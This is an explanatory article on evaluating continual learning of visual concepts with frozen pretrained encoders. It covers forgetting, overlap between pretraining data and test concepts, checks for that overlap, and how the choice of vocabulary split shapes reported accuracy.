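# Continual Learning of New Visual Concepts with Frozen Encoders: Splitting the Vocabulary and Measuring Forgetting

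## What the evaluation tests

Continual learning means training a machine-learning system on data that arrives in stages, with the aim that it keeps its earlier abilities as it gains new ones. In image recognition, each stage usually brings a batch of visual concepts, such as ten more kinds of animal or the products a shop added this month. Many current systems start from a large network already trained on a huge image collection. Their builders fix that network's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and train only a small part on top of it. To evaluate such a system, a tester teaches it the concepts batch by batch and measures after each batch how well it recognises everything taught so far.

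Freezing the encoder removes one cause of forgetting. Accuracy on older concepts can still fall for other reasons, and a single accuracy figure combines their effects.

### The parts, and one run

The fixed network is an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called the image's feature. An encoder is frozen when none of its weights change while new concepts arrive. A classifier then maps this feature to a concept name, and it is often the only part that learns. One simple classifier stores the average feature of each concept's training images, called the class mean, and gives a new image the name of the concept whose mean is closest to the image's feature.

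The vocabulary is the full list of concept names in the evaluation. The system starts with the known concepts and learns the new ones in sessions. Each session provides training images for one batch of new concepts, without full access to earlier images. When tested, the system picks one name from a candidate list. Research papers usually call a concept a "class" and a session a "task".

For example, a vocabulary of 100 concepts might contain 50 known concepts and 50 new ones, introduced over five sessions of ten. The image counts below come from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs with 500 training and 100 test images per concept.

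1. Before the first session, the classifier computes 50 class means from the 25,000 training images of the known concepts. The tester then runs the 5,000 test images of those concepts, with 50 names on the candidate list.
2. Session 1 brings 5,000 training images of ten new concepts. The classifier adds ten class means, and the system discards the images. The next test covers 6,000 images and 60 names. The other 40 concepts are still unseen, so neither their photographs nor their names enter the test.
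3. Sessions 2 to 5 go the same way, with 70, 80, 90 and finally 100 names on the list.

The run yields six scores. Guessing would score 2% on the first test and 1% on the last. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, proposed testing after every batch on all the concepts taught so far. They summarised a run by the mean of its scores, called the average incremental accuracy. Other papers report only the last score, called the final accuracy. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, would label this run CIFAR-100 (50/6), a shorthand useful for reading results tables, which means 50 concepts in the first batch and six batches in all.

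Suppose "otter" is a known concept and "beaver" arrives in session 3. Before session 3, a murky photograph of an otter lies closest to the otter mean, and the system names it correctly. Afterwards, the photograph lies slightly closer to the new beaver mean, and the system names it incorrectly. Neither the encoder nor the otter mean has changed, but the test is harder because there are more candidates. A joint classifier, which is the same kind of classifier fitted once on the data of all 100 concepts, would make the same mistake. Masana and colleagues point out that standard forgetting scores wrongly count this effect as forgetting, so they rely on average accuracy.

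### Catastrophic forgetting

Forgetting in the stricter sense comes from the training itself. Gradient training changes the weights in small steps that lower the error on the images at hand:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the error on the current images and η for the step size. In a later session, L covers only the new concepts, so the updates can move the weights far from values that worked for the old ones. The resulting sharp loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

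Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with addition facts. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a small network on the 17 "one's" facts (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had learned them thoroughly, and then on the 17 "two's" facts. Correct answers on the one's facts fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the two's facts, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second set of word pairs also forget some of the first set, but gradually, and McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because of this contrast.

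According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues expected milder interference in 1986, guessing that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old material. The paper also rules out a lack of room in the network as the cause, since the same network can learn both sets of material when training mixes them. Mixing therefore prevents the forgetting, but it requires the old images. Masana and colleagues list reasons why a system may not be able to retrain on them: a robot has limited storage, health-privacy law can forbid keeping patient data, and retraining on everything is expensive.

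Holding the weights fixed also prevents forgetting, but it limits learning. A system must change enough to learn the new concepts without changing so much that it loses the old ones. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. Freezing the encoder fully favours stability in that part of the system.

### Testing with and without the session label

In task-incremental testing, the system receives each test image along with the session in which it learned the concept, so it chooses only among the names from that session. In class-incremental testing, it receives only the image and has to choose among all the concepts taught so far. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, give the example of a system that learns cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later. This system never has to tell a cat from a cow in task-incremental testing.

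They ran both tests on CIFAR-100, in ten sessions of ten concepts each. The lower layers of their network were pretrained on a similar dataset that shared no concepts with CIFAR-100, and stayed frozen while the layers above them learned. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Session label given | No session label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, one session after another | 61.43 | 7.71 |
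| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.34 | 8.24 |
| Joint training on all data | 78.78 | 49.78 |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier sessions. It comes within three points of joint training when the label is given, but is barely better than doing nothing about forgetting when it isn't. The first column covers only the easier setting, so someone who read only that column would miss this failure.

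Joint training, which involves no sequence of sessions, loses 29 points between the two columns because it has to choose among 100 names instead of ten. When the label is missing, plain sequential training falls another 42 points below joint training, and this gap comes from the order of learning. Masana and colleagues explain that keeping old abilities intact is not enough, because a system that separates cats from dogs, and cows from horses, may never have had a training step that compared a cat with a cow. They call this inter-task confusion. They also describe a bias towards the most recent session, which arises because the classifier learned its scores for different sessions separately, so the scores are not on a common scale.

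Class-incremental testing is the usual choice for frozen encoders. It fits most uses better because a person who photographs an animal does not know when the system learned that animal's name. *TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) states the set-up in the strict form that many current papers adopt: sessions share no concepts, and the system trains only on the current session's images, stores no earlier images, and receives no session label at test time.

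### Why people freeze the encoder

The main benefit of freezing the encoder is that an image's features stay the same, so statistics from different sessions remain comparable. If the encoder changes in session 4, the class means from sessions 1 to 3 no longer match its features, and the system needs the old images to recompute them. Rebuffi and colleagues update their encoder, so they store example images instead of features. With a frozen encoder, Wang and colleagues can discard both the images and their individual features. For each concept, they keep only the number of training images, the mean feature, and a matrix that records how the features scatter around the mean.

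Freezing the encoder also reduces computation, because each training image needs only one pass through it and no gradients. The system can then reuse the stored result, as *CIFNet* (2025) describes. When a session supplies only a few images per concept, updating a large network makes it overfit them and forget earlier material, so most methods for that setting freeze the encoder after learning the first batch, according to *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own* (2026).

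If the classifier on top of the frozen encoder uses class means, the order in which concepts arrive doesn't affect the final score. Each mean depends only on its own concept's images, so any order and any division into sessions produces the same set of means, as *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) states explicitly. Scores after earlier sessions still depend on which concepts came first.

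Freezing the encoder means its features cannot improve. If it assigns otters and beavers nearly identical features, no amount of training in the classifier will separate them. *CIFNet* states the assumption that the encoder's features carry over to every future concept, which may not hold when the new images look very different from the pretraining images.

### From a weak baseline to a strong one

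Rebuffi and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 as a baseline called "fixed representation". They trained a network from scratch on the first batch of concepts, then froze everything except the output layer. In each later session, they trained only the output weights for the new concepts, then froze those too.

"iCaRL: Incremental Classifier and Representation Learning" compared a fixed representation with three alternatives. Finetuning kept training the whole network on each new batch with no protection against forgetting. LwF.MC added a penalty for departing from the network's earlier outputs on old concepts. iCaRL combined that penalty with a small store of old images. Finetuning came last in every comparison, and after the final batch it gave every test image a name from that batch. The fixed representation usually came third, behind LwF.MC, and favoured names from the first batch. iCaRL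 was best. With ten concepts per batch on CIFAR-100, its average incremental accuracy was 64.1%, against 44.4% for LwF.MC, while the same network trained on all the data at once reached 68.6%.

The exception was the full ImageNet benchmark, with 1,000 concepts in batches of 100, where the fixed representation beat LwF.MC. An encoder learns far more from a first batch of 100 varied concepts than from a first batch of ten. Masana and colleagues later repeated the baseline on CIFAR-100 with ten batches of ten. Every variant had 80.7% accuracy after the first batch. After the tenth, accuracy was 7.9% for finetuning and 14.4% for the fixed representation. Freezing the encoder while continuing to train the output weights of old concepts gave 5.3%, worse than not freezing at all. In their experiments, freezing also worked much better after a larger or more diverse first batch.

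The baseline was weak largely because its encoder had seen so little. Pretraining on a large outside collection supplies the rich first batch it lacked. Shanahan, Kaplanis and Mitrović (2021), in *Encoders and Ensembles for Task-Free Continual Learning*, froze an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and put an ensemble of simple classifiers on top. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 batches of five classes, they reached 55.3% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the best earlier result they cite. The earlier method had no pretrained encoder, so much of the gain comes from pretraining. They note that forgetting "can still creep in downstream of the encoder", and a single ordinary classifier in place of the ensemble reached only 3.8%.

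Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, made the same point with a simpler method. They froze a vision transformer (a newer network design) pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger labelled collection, and split CIFAR-100 into ten sessions of ten concepts. Class means reached a final accuracy of 83.70%, while an output layer trained by gradient descent on the same frozen encoder reached 17.72%. Both used the same features, so the 66-point difference comes from the classifier alone. Joint training from the same pretrained weights scored 90.85%. The class means would be the same if the system had received all the data at once, so learning in sequence accounts for none of the seven-point gap between them and joint training.

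The disadvantage of freezing the encoder is clearer on harder images. On ImageNet-R, where familiar objects appear as cartoons, graffiti or origami, class means scored 55.56% and joint training 79.13%. L2P, which learns small additional inputs to adjust the features of the same pretrained network, scored 61.57%. Methods that leave the encoder unchanged have since become more competitive. Wang and colleagues froze both the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and obtained the highest average accuracy across nine datasets among the methods they compared.

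Pretraining creates a problem that the 2016 baseline did not have. The millions of outside images used to train an encoder may already include the concepts that the evaluation counts as new. Masana and colleagues excluded methods that need such pretraining from their comparison to avoid this advantage.

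## Checking what the encoder already knows

A pretrained encoder has already finished one round of learning when session 1 begins. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this round as an initial learning session that conventional research has overlooked. If it included thousands of zebra photographs, a later session on zebras will add little. The score on the "new" concept will be high, but the tester can't tell from it when the learning took place.

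Pretraining overlap is the presence of supposedly new concepts, or of the test images themselves, in the encoder's pretraining data. It can raise scores and distort measurements of forgetting. For example, if the pretraining data contain all 50 known concepts of a run and none of the 50 new ones, the encoder will probably give the known concepts well-separated features. They then lose little accuracy as the candidate list grows, and readers credit the method with good retention. If the data contained the new concepts instead, the same method would seem to forget more.

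### Four meanings of "unknown"

When a paper calls a concept "unknown" or "novel", it may mean only that the concept has not yet appeared in the continual-learning run. *Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) calls an image unknown if it belongs to none of the classes learned so far. By this definition, zebras are unknown until the session that introduces zebra photographs, even if the encoder was pretrained on thousands of them.

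A concept can also be absent from the pretraining labels but present in the images. For example, an encoder whose labels included "zebra" but not "giraffe" was never trained to tell giraffes from other animals. It may still have processed pictures of giraffes, because a photograph labelled "zebra" can show one in the background.

Absence from the pretraining images is a stricter condition. A product that went on sale after the encoder's developers collected their images meets it, but a new photograph of an older kind of object does not. For example, ObjectNet, a test set of household objects, is newer than CLIP's training data, so CLIP cannot have trained on its images. But CLIP has certainly trained on other pictures of the objects it contains, such as chairs.

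Finally, the encoder's features may distinguish a concept with no name attached. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) reports a unit that responds to rugs in a model trained on one child's surroundings and nearby speech, although the word "rug" never occurred in that speech.

Which meaning a tester needs depends on the claim.

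| Claim | What must be true of the new concepts |
|---|---|
| The system adds concepts without losing earlier ones | The run has not taught them yet |
| The features also work for concepts outside the encoder's label list | The pretraining labels do not include them |
| The system learned to recognise something it had never encountered | The pretraining images do not show them |
| The system learned a name for something its features already distinguished | The features separate them, but no name is attached |

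The first claim is the easiest to support and often the one that matters in practice. A shop that adds products every month needs a classifier that keeps working, wherever the features came from. CIFAR-100 consists of everyday animals, plants and objects, which an encoder pretrained on web images has probably already seen. A run on CIFAR-100 with such an encoder therefore supports only the first claim unless the researchers offer further evidence.

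### "Unseen" classes in the encoder's training set

Researchers in zero-shot learning encountered pretraining overlap years ago. Their systems have to recognise classes without any training images of them, using descriptions such as a list of attributes ("striped", "has hooves"). Accuracy on these classes is called zero-shot accuracy. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Schiele and Akata, 2017) compared ten methods on five datasets. The image features came from a network that was pretrained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes and not trained further, so it was effectively a frozen encoder.

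They then checked the "unseen" test classes of four popular benchmarks against those 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark | "Unseen" test classes | Of these, in ImageNet's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| aPY (objects and animals) | 12 | 7, including zebra, wolf and mug |
| AWA (animals) | 10 | 6, including leopard and giant panda |
| SUN (scenes) | 72 | 6, including restaurant and bridge |
| CUB (bird species) | 50 | 1, the indigo bunting |

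All the methods were more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the rest. Xian and colleagues argue that extracting features is part of training, so a class that the encoder trained on does not count as unseen, even if the classifier on top has never been given an image of it.

They proposed new splits with the same number of test classes, all chosen from outside ImageNet's 1,000. The new splits also hold back some images of the training classes to measure accuracy on old and new classes together. Clean splits can leave small datasets with fewer training images. In aPY, training images fell from 12,695 to 5,932, partly because of the held-back images, while test images from unseen classes rose from 2,644 to 7,924.

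For tests on ImageNet itself, they trained on the 1,000 classes and tested on others from the full collection of about 21,000, grouped by distance in ImageNet's category hierarchy. Of these, 1,509 are within two steps of a training class and 7,678 are within three. The grouping lets a tester vary how new the test classes are, which is useful because a close relative of a pretraining class may look very familiar despite its new name.

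According to *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018), almost all previous methods had used the old splits. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) notes that every method performed significantly worse on the new splits. It still reports its own results on the old splits, including 85.81% on AWA, but calls them inconclusive as evidence of zero-shot learning.

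Overlap may not explain the whole drop, because the new splits test different classes, which may be harder. The new splits are also free of overlap only for encoders pretrained on those 1,000 classes. Reusing them with an encoder pretrained on web captions or the full ImageNet probably brings the overlap back.

### Pretraining without the test concepts

One remedy is to change the test classes, and the other is to keep them and change the encoder. In *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay*, Kim, Ke and Liu (2022) manually removed 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes because they were identical or similar to classes in their benchmarks, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They pretrained a vision transformer on the remaining 611 classes and used it for every method they compared. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, averaged over five experiments, for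 the two strongest existing methods.

| Method | No pretraining | Pretrained on 611 classes |
|---|---|---|
| DER++, which stores old images and trains on them again | 46.88 | 66.89 |
| PASS, which generates substitutes for old data | 32.42 | 68.25 |

The gains of 20 and 36 points cannot come from labels that match the test concepts, because those labels had been removed. Pretraining on other concepts evidently produces features useful for concepts outside the label list, which is the second claim in the table above.

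Measuring how much overlap would have raised the scores would require pretraining the same network on all 1,000 classes as well. A fair comparison would also include an encoder pretrained on 611 randomly chosen classes, because removing 39% of the classes weakens an encoder regardless of which ones are removed. Kim and colleagues also inserted small trainable modules into each layer and kept training those and the normalisation layers, so the encoder was not completely frozen and the scores reflect some learning inside it. Removing a class removes its labelled photographs, but the object may still appear in the background of other photographs.

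Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?*, did the reverse and deliberately included a benchmark that overlaps completely with the pretraining data. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used Split Mini-ImageNet, which consists of 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, to test the case where the new data closely resemble the pretraining data. They continued to train the whole network and went through each session's images only once. The table gives accuracy in per cent, from scratch and then with pretraining, for iCaRL and SCR, which both store old images.

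| Benchmark | iCaRL | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Split Mini-ImageNet (100 pretraining classes) | 11.61 → 72.40 | 33.87 → 67.94 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 14.26 → 56.64 | 25.80 → 51.93 |
| Split CUB200 (bird species) | 1.82 → 39.95 | 5.64 → 43.03 |

For iCaRL, the gain from pretraining is largest on Mini-ImageNet, where the overlap is total, at 61 points compared with 42 and 38 on the other benchmarks. For SCR, it is largest on the birds, at 37 points compared with 34 on Mini-ImageNet. Overlap is therefore only one of several influences. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and the versions trained from scratch used a slimmer network and, on most datasets, smaller images. Pretraining helps a great deal, but these figures can't be used to measure how much of the gain comes from overlap.

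Both studies give firmer evidence that pretraining changes which method performs better. PASS trails DER++ by 14 points without pretraining but leads by one point with it, and pretraining also moves iCaRL ahead of SCR on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet.

### Copies of the test images

An encoder pretrained on web images comes with no clear list of classes to remove, but if the training data are public, a tester can search them for copies of the test images. CLIP's developers did this for their own model, which had trained on about 400 million image–caption pairs. They trained a duplicate detector, split each of 35 test sets into images with and without a match in the training data, and subtracted the accuracy on the unmatched images from the accuracy on the full set.

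CLIP's developers found matches in its training data for 2.2% of the images in the median dataset and for none in nine datasets. The overlap rarely shifted a dataset's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset with 12.1% overlap. Country211, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken, had the highest overlap, 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points. The developers suggest this is because the duplicates' captions often didn't mention the location.

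Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched more widely, across 20 splits of seven datasets. They found copies of 4.64% of ImageNet's test samples and 10.67% of OpenImages' test samples in LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They then took a CLIP-style model pretrained on LAION and, without further training, tested it on ImageNet's validation images.

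| ImageNet validation images | Number | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.18 |
| Near-identical image in LAION | 2,281 | 67.65 |
| No such image found | 47,719 | 53.54 |
| Random sample of the same size | 2,281 | 54.84 |

Accuracy is 14 points higher on the images with a near-identical counterpart in the training data. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the model having seen those images, and warn that comparing models with different leakage rates is unfair. CLIP's developers played the problem down, but the two sets of results are compatible because few images leak, so dropping all of them lowers the overall score by only 0.64 points.

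Part of the 14-point gap may arise because widely copied images are also clearer or more typical pictures of their subject. A random sample does not control for that. CLIP's developers found the opposite effect in a video dataset, where accuracy was about 20 points lower on the apparent duplicates, many of which were black transition frames.

Overlap can also lower a score when the duplicated images have conflicting labels. Ramos and colleagues found that 789 ImageNet validation images have an identical copy in the training set, and that 778 of these copies have a different label. A standard network trained on that set classified 80.37% of all the validation images correctly, but only 29.18% of those 778, apparently because it had memorised the other label. A low score on such images is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the features.

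Copies of test images are only a small part of pretraining overlap. Even if a tester deletes every leaked zebra photograph from the test set, the encoder has still trained on many other photographs of zebras.

### Features without names

Ke and colleagues examined a model that another research group had trained on the experience of a single child. Its training data were 600,285 frames from a head camera the child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, paired with 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child. The model learned to match frames with utterances. Ke and colleagues asked whether it had also learned to distinguish objects that nobody named.

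To find out, they first labelled the network's units. They used CLIP to score how well each of 30,427 words fitted each image in a probe set, then gave each unit the word whose scores best matched the unit's responses. Then they tested the labels. For "rug", they presented four photographs, one of them of a rug, and counted a success when the "rug" unit responded most strongly to the rug photograph.

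The units succeeded 76.81% of the time for objects missing from the recorded speech and 79.50% of the time for objects mentioned in it, compared with 25% for guessing. A second network, trained on the same child's video without speech, reached 77.96% on the objects missing from the speech. Names seem to have made little difference to these features.

The result has several limitations. CLIP supplied the labels, and some were spurious. A copy of the network with random weights received labels matching about 28% of the object names in the test, compared with just under half for the trained network. The probe images included the object photographs later used in the test, which favours units that happen to fit them. An object entered the test only if some unit carried its name. The researchers could not check how often a rug appeared in the child's video because they had no access to it. The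 study makes it likely that the network distinguishes some unnamed objects, but does not establish which or how many.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, had more control because they withheld the names themselves. They froze an image encoder and a small language model and trained only a linear layer between them on captioned photographs. They removed everything to do with zebras, bananas, pizza, umbrellas and toothbrushes from the training pairs. Both frozen parts already covered these five concepts. The image encoder had learned them as ImageNet classes, and a tester can check the language model by asking it, for example, what a zebra is. The researchers ran the same experiment on a retrieval system that picks a matching text for an image, and on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much larger model that describes images,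 with ten more concepts. The table shows how often each system detected the concept in a photograph of it.

| System | All training pairs (%) | Concept's pairs removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model | 84.0 | 1.2 |
| Small retrieval model | 81.0 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.3 | 21.5 |

More elaborate connecting layers did not help the small captioning model, which stayed at about 2%. In its wrong answers, the large model described one pizza as a big round pie with a crust, and one zebra as a giraffe with black and white stripes. The language model was receiving visual information but lacked the link to the right word.

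Near-zero accuracy on a concept's name is weak evidence that the encoder was never trained on the concept. If a system with a frozen encoder goes from 1% to 80% accuracy on zebras after one session, it is better described as having learned what zebras are called than as having learned what they look like, since the encoder's features for zebra photographs have not changed.

### Four checks, from cheap to expensive

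The tester should run the first three checks before session 1 and keep the results for each concept separately.

1. **Match the names.** Compare every name in the vocabulary with the encoder's pretraining labels, or search the captions if it learned from captions. Include plurals, synonyms, alternative spellings, and broader and narrower terms, since an encoder with "Persian cat" among its labels has trained on cats.

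This check misses anything that the labels and captions leave out, such as objects in the background. It can also miss spelling variants. Gideoni and colleagues at first filtered their data for "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", so about 20 image–text pairs slipped through, and the large model then detected toothbrushes much more often. Some matches are false, because a word like "crane" names both a bird and a machine. The check is impossible when an encoder's training data is private, and it is then safer to assume that the data included everyday concepts.

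2. **Search for near-duplicate images.** Compute features for the test images and the pretraining images with one and the same encoder, and find the closest pretraining image for each test image. Ramos and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two features point in exactly the same direction. They count a pair as identical from 0.98 and as near-identical from 0.95. If the leaked images cannot come out of the training data, they recommend removing them from the test set.

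These thresholds keep false alarms extremely rare but miss most altered copies. The 0.95 threshold caught only 16% of copies that had been rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise changed. A looser threshold catches more, but someone has to check the matches by eye. CLIP's developers noticed that CIFAR-100's tiny pictures of birds and planes produced many false matches. A clean result covers only the test images, so the encoder may still have trained on other photographs of the same concept.

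3. **Measure zero-shot accuracy for each concept.** If the encoder has a matching text encoder, as CLIP does, test it on the whole vocabulary before teaching anything. A concept that already scores 90% leaves the run at most ten points to add. An average over the vocabulary would hide such concepts among the difficult ones. Small differences between concepts mean little, though: with 100 test images per concept, a score near 50% has a standard error of five points.

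A high zero-shot score is good evidence that the system can already name the concept. A low score is ambiguous, as the withheld zebras show. It helps to add a small probe that computes class means from a few labelled training images of each concept and tests again. If accuracy rises sharply, the features already separated the concept. The probe doesn't show whether the encoder trained on that concept or whether its general features happen to suffice. An encoder with no text side has no zero-shot score, so only the probe can be used.

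4. **Retrain the encoder without the concepts.** This is the only check that changes the encoder's past, so it comes closest to measuring what the overlap contributes. It takes three encoders with the same design. One trains on all the data, one on the data without the new concepts, and one on data from which the tester has removed an equal amount of unrelated material. The gap between the last two estimates the effect of overlap, separate from the effect of having less data.

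The result depends on how well the filter removed the withheld concepts. Gideoni and colleagues removed texts that named a withheld concept and images whose CLIP similarity to it exceeded a threshold. When they tightened that threshold for the large model from 0.25 to 0.2, its accuracy on the withheld concepts fell by around half, so some of the original 21.5% may have come from leaked examples. Related concepts are a further difficulty, because an encoder trained on horses has learned much of what it needs for zebras. Finally, the result comes from retrained encoders, so it shows roughly how much overlap can matter, but not how much it matters in a particular public encoder.

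Few testers can afford to retrain a large encoder. They can instead use concepts that first appeared after the pretraining data was collected, or report accuracy separately for concepts with and without a match in the first two checks. If the concepts with a match score much higher, the overall accuracy should not be used to support any claim beyond the first row of the table of claims.

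## Dividing the vocabulary and ordering the new concepts

Once the tester knows what the encoder already covers, they decide which concepts count as known, how many new ones arrive in each session, and in what order. These decisions can change the score more than switching methods does. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) taught one method, L2P, the same six CIFAR-100 concepts in every possible order, and its final accuracy ranged from 71.83% to 92.50%.

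### The standard divisions

Many papers describe a division with a shorthand such as "B50 Inc10". *When Classes Evolve* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the number after B as the size of a special first batch, and the number after Inc as how many new concepts each later session brings. B0 means there is no special first batch, so all sessions have the same size. The table lists common divisions.

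| Division | Known concepts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sessions, CIFAR-100 (B0 Inc10) | none | ten sessions of 10 |
| Equal sessions, ImageNet-R (B0 Inc20) | none | ten sessions of 20 |
| Half first, CIFAR-100 (B50 Inc10) | 50 | five sessions of 10 |
| Half first, ImageNet | 500 | ten sessions of 50 |
| Large known set, ImageNet | 800 | one session of 40 |
| Few-shot, CIFAR-100 | 60 | eight sessions of 5, with five images per concept |
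| Few-shot, CUB-200 (bird species) | 100 | ten sessions of 10, with five images per concept |
| Open-vocabulary detection, COCO | 48 | 17, with no labelled examples |
| Open-vocabulary detection, LVIS | 866 | 337, with no labelled examples |

When the vocabulary is divided into equal sessions, the first batch is small, so a system without a pretrained encoder starts with weak features, as the 2016 baseline did. Wu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022) measured how much the size of that batch matters in *Class-Incremental Learning with Strong Pre-trained Models*. They pretrained a small network on 40 to 800 ImageNet concepts, then taught it new ones with the encoder either frozen or trained further. Freezing the encoder greatly lowered accuracy on the new concepts when the network had been pretrained on only a few. The loss was much smaller with 800, though it did not disappear.

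Equal sessions also raise the average incremental accuracy, because the early tests include few wrong names. The first test has ten candidate names under B0 Inc10 and 50 under B50 Inc10. Two systems with the same final accuracy can therefore have quite different averages, and an average from one division is a poor guide to an average from the other.

**Starting with half or more of the concepts.** A large known set gives the system a good start but also dominates the final score. Wu and colleagues divide the vocabulary into 800 known and 40 new concepts, so known concepts make up 95% of the test. Their method keeps the pretrained network frozen, trains a copy of its last block on the new concepts, and combines the outputs of the two. It also stores ten images per concept. Two settings control how far the combination favours new concepts over known ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent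 for a small network.

| System | All 840 | Known 800 | New 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen for overall accuracy | 63.24 | 63.77 | 52.67 |
| Settings chosen for the mean of known and new | 58.90 | 57.73 | 82.40 |
| Joint training on all data | 63.80 | 63.94 | 61.00 |
| Plain further training on the new concepts | 4.18 | 0.01 | 87.63 |

Moving from the first row to the second raises accuracy by 30 points on the new concepts and lowers it by six on the known ones, yet overall accuracy falls by more than four points. Ranking systems by overall accuracy would therefore favor the first, which learned the new concepts less well. With the encoder completely frozen and intermediate settings, the method reached 65.07% on the new concepts, against 75.37% with the trained copy. Accuracy on the known concepts differed by less than a point, so the overall score barely reflects the ten-point loss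 on the new ones.

**Few-shot streams.** *Breaking Forgetting* (Kang, Qian and Lu, 2025) uses the customary sizes of 60 known concepts with full training data, followed by eight sessions that each add five new concepts with five images apiece. Five images give only a rough estimate of a concept's mean feature, so the new concepts are hard to learn. A failure to learn them is also easy to miss, because 60 of the 100 concepts in the last test are known. A system that recognises 80% of the known images and none of the new ones still scores 48%.

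Accuracy can fall as concepts are added even when a system forgets nothing, and this has apparently happened in practice. Khan, Al-Atrash and Ayub (2026), in *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, re-ran ten published methods on the CIFAR-100 stream. One of them, ADBS, scored 80.53% before the first new session and 48.32% after the last. With 100 test images per concept, both scores correspond to 4,832 correct answers, out of 6,000 at the start and 10,000 at the end. The scores after the seven sessions in between give the same count. The obvious explanation is that the system kept everything it knew and never correctly named a new concept, though the fault may lie in the re-run rather than in ADBS. A reader who sees accuracy drop from 81% to 48% would take it for forgetting, but the run shows no sign of any. ADBS still finished ahead of one of the other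 nine methods.

Khan and colleagues also object that the stream is short and comes from a single dataset, so features fitted to the first 60 concepts probably suit the other 40. They added a stream of 80 ImageNet sessions and tests in which later sessions come from a different dataset, and they report that methods that use a frozen encoder do poorly in both. They have an interest in that conclusion because their own method keeps training part of the network, but their objection to the short stream doesn't depend on it.

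**Open-vocabulary detection.** A detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. In open-vocabulary detection, it trains on labelled boxes for a base set of known concepts, then must find objects from a novel set of unseen concepts, given only their names. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, usually has 48 base and 17 novel concepts. LVIS has a much longer vocabulary, and its novel set is the 337 rarest concepts.

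This division tests whether a model can find an object from its name alone. It has no sessions, so it can't measure how learning new concepts affects old ones. The novel objects may also appear in the training photographs without a bounding box, in which case only their labels are new.

### Choosing which concepts are new

Most evaluations pick the new concepts at random. Known and new concepts are then equally difficult on average, and repeated draws show how much the result depends on the choice. However, a random new concept usually has close relatives among the known ones. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, for example, so a randomly chosen new breed is added to many known ones. The frozen encoder probably already produces good features for it, and the main difficulty is distinguishing it from similar breeds.

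A tester can instead divide by meaning, so that the new concepts are of a different kind. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of dividing ImageNet:

- In the random split, they drew 800 known and 40 new concepts.
- In the domain-changing split, inanimate objects were known and animals were new.
- In the style-changing split, they merged five pairs of similar concepts. Acoustic and electric guitars, for example, became "guitar", with one type in the known photographs and the other in the new ones.

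In each split, five concepts were in both the known and the new set, with different photographs in each. The table compares joint training on all the data with the incremental method at settings that balance overall accuracy against the average of the groups. Each cell gives the two results in that order, in per cent.

| Split | All concepts | New concepts only | Five shared concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
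| Random | 60.25 / 57.99 | 56.91 / 74.02 | 68.00 / 65.33 |
| Inanimate to animate | 57.95 / 55.66 | 80.11 / 81.75 | 65.60 / 75.20 |
| Style-changing | 64.33 / 61.02 | 62.06 / 79.58 | 76.80 / 75.60 |

The incremental method scored eight points higher on new concepts when they were animals than when they were chosen at random. Joint training scored 23 points higher on the animals, so they were easier to recognise in this set-up, probably because animals have few look-alikes on a list of mostly inanimate objects. The eight-point difference therefore does not show that unfamiliar kinds of things are easier to learn. Overall, the incremental method scored 2.3 points below joint training in both splits.

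Scores are also hard to compare across rows because the known set in the animal split is smaller and contains different concepts. In the random and animal splits, the known concepts had only about half their training images, which may explain part of the higher scores in the style-changing row. Each division therefore needs its own joint training run as a reference.

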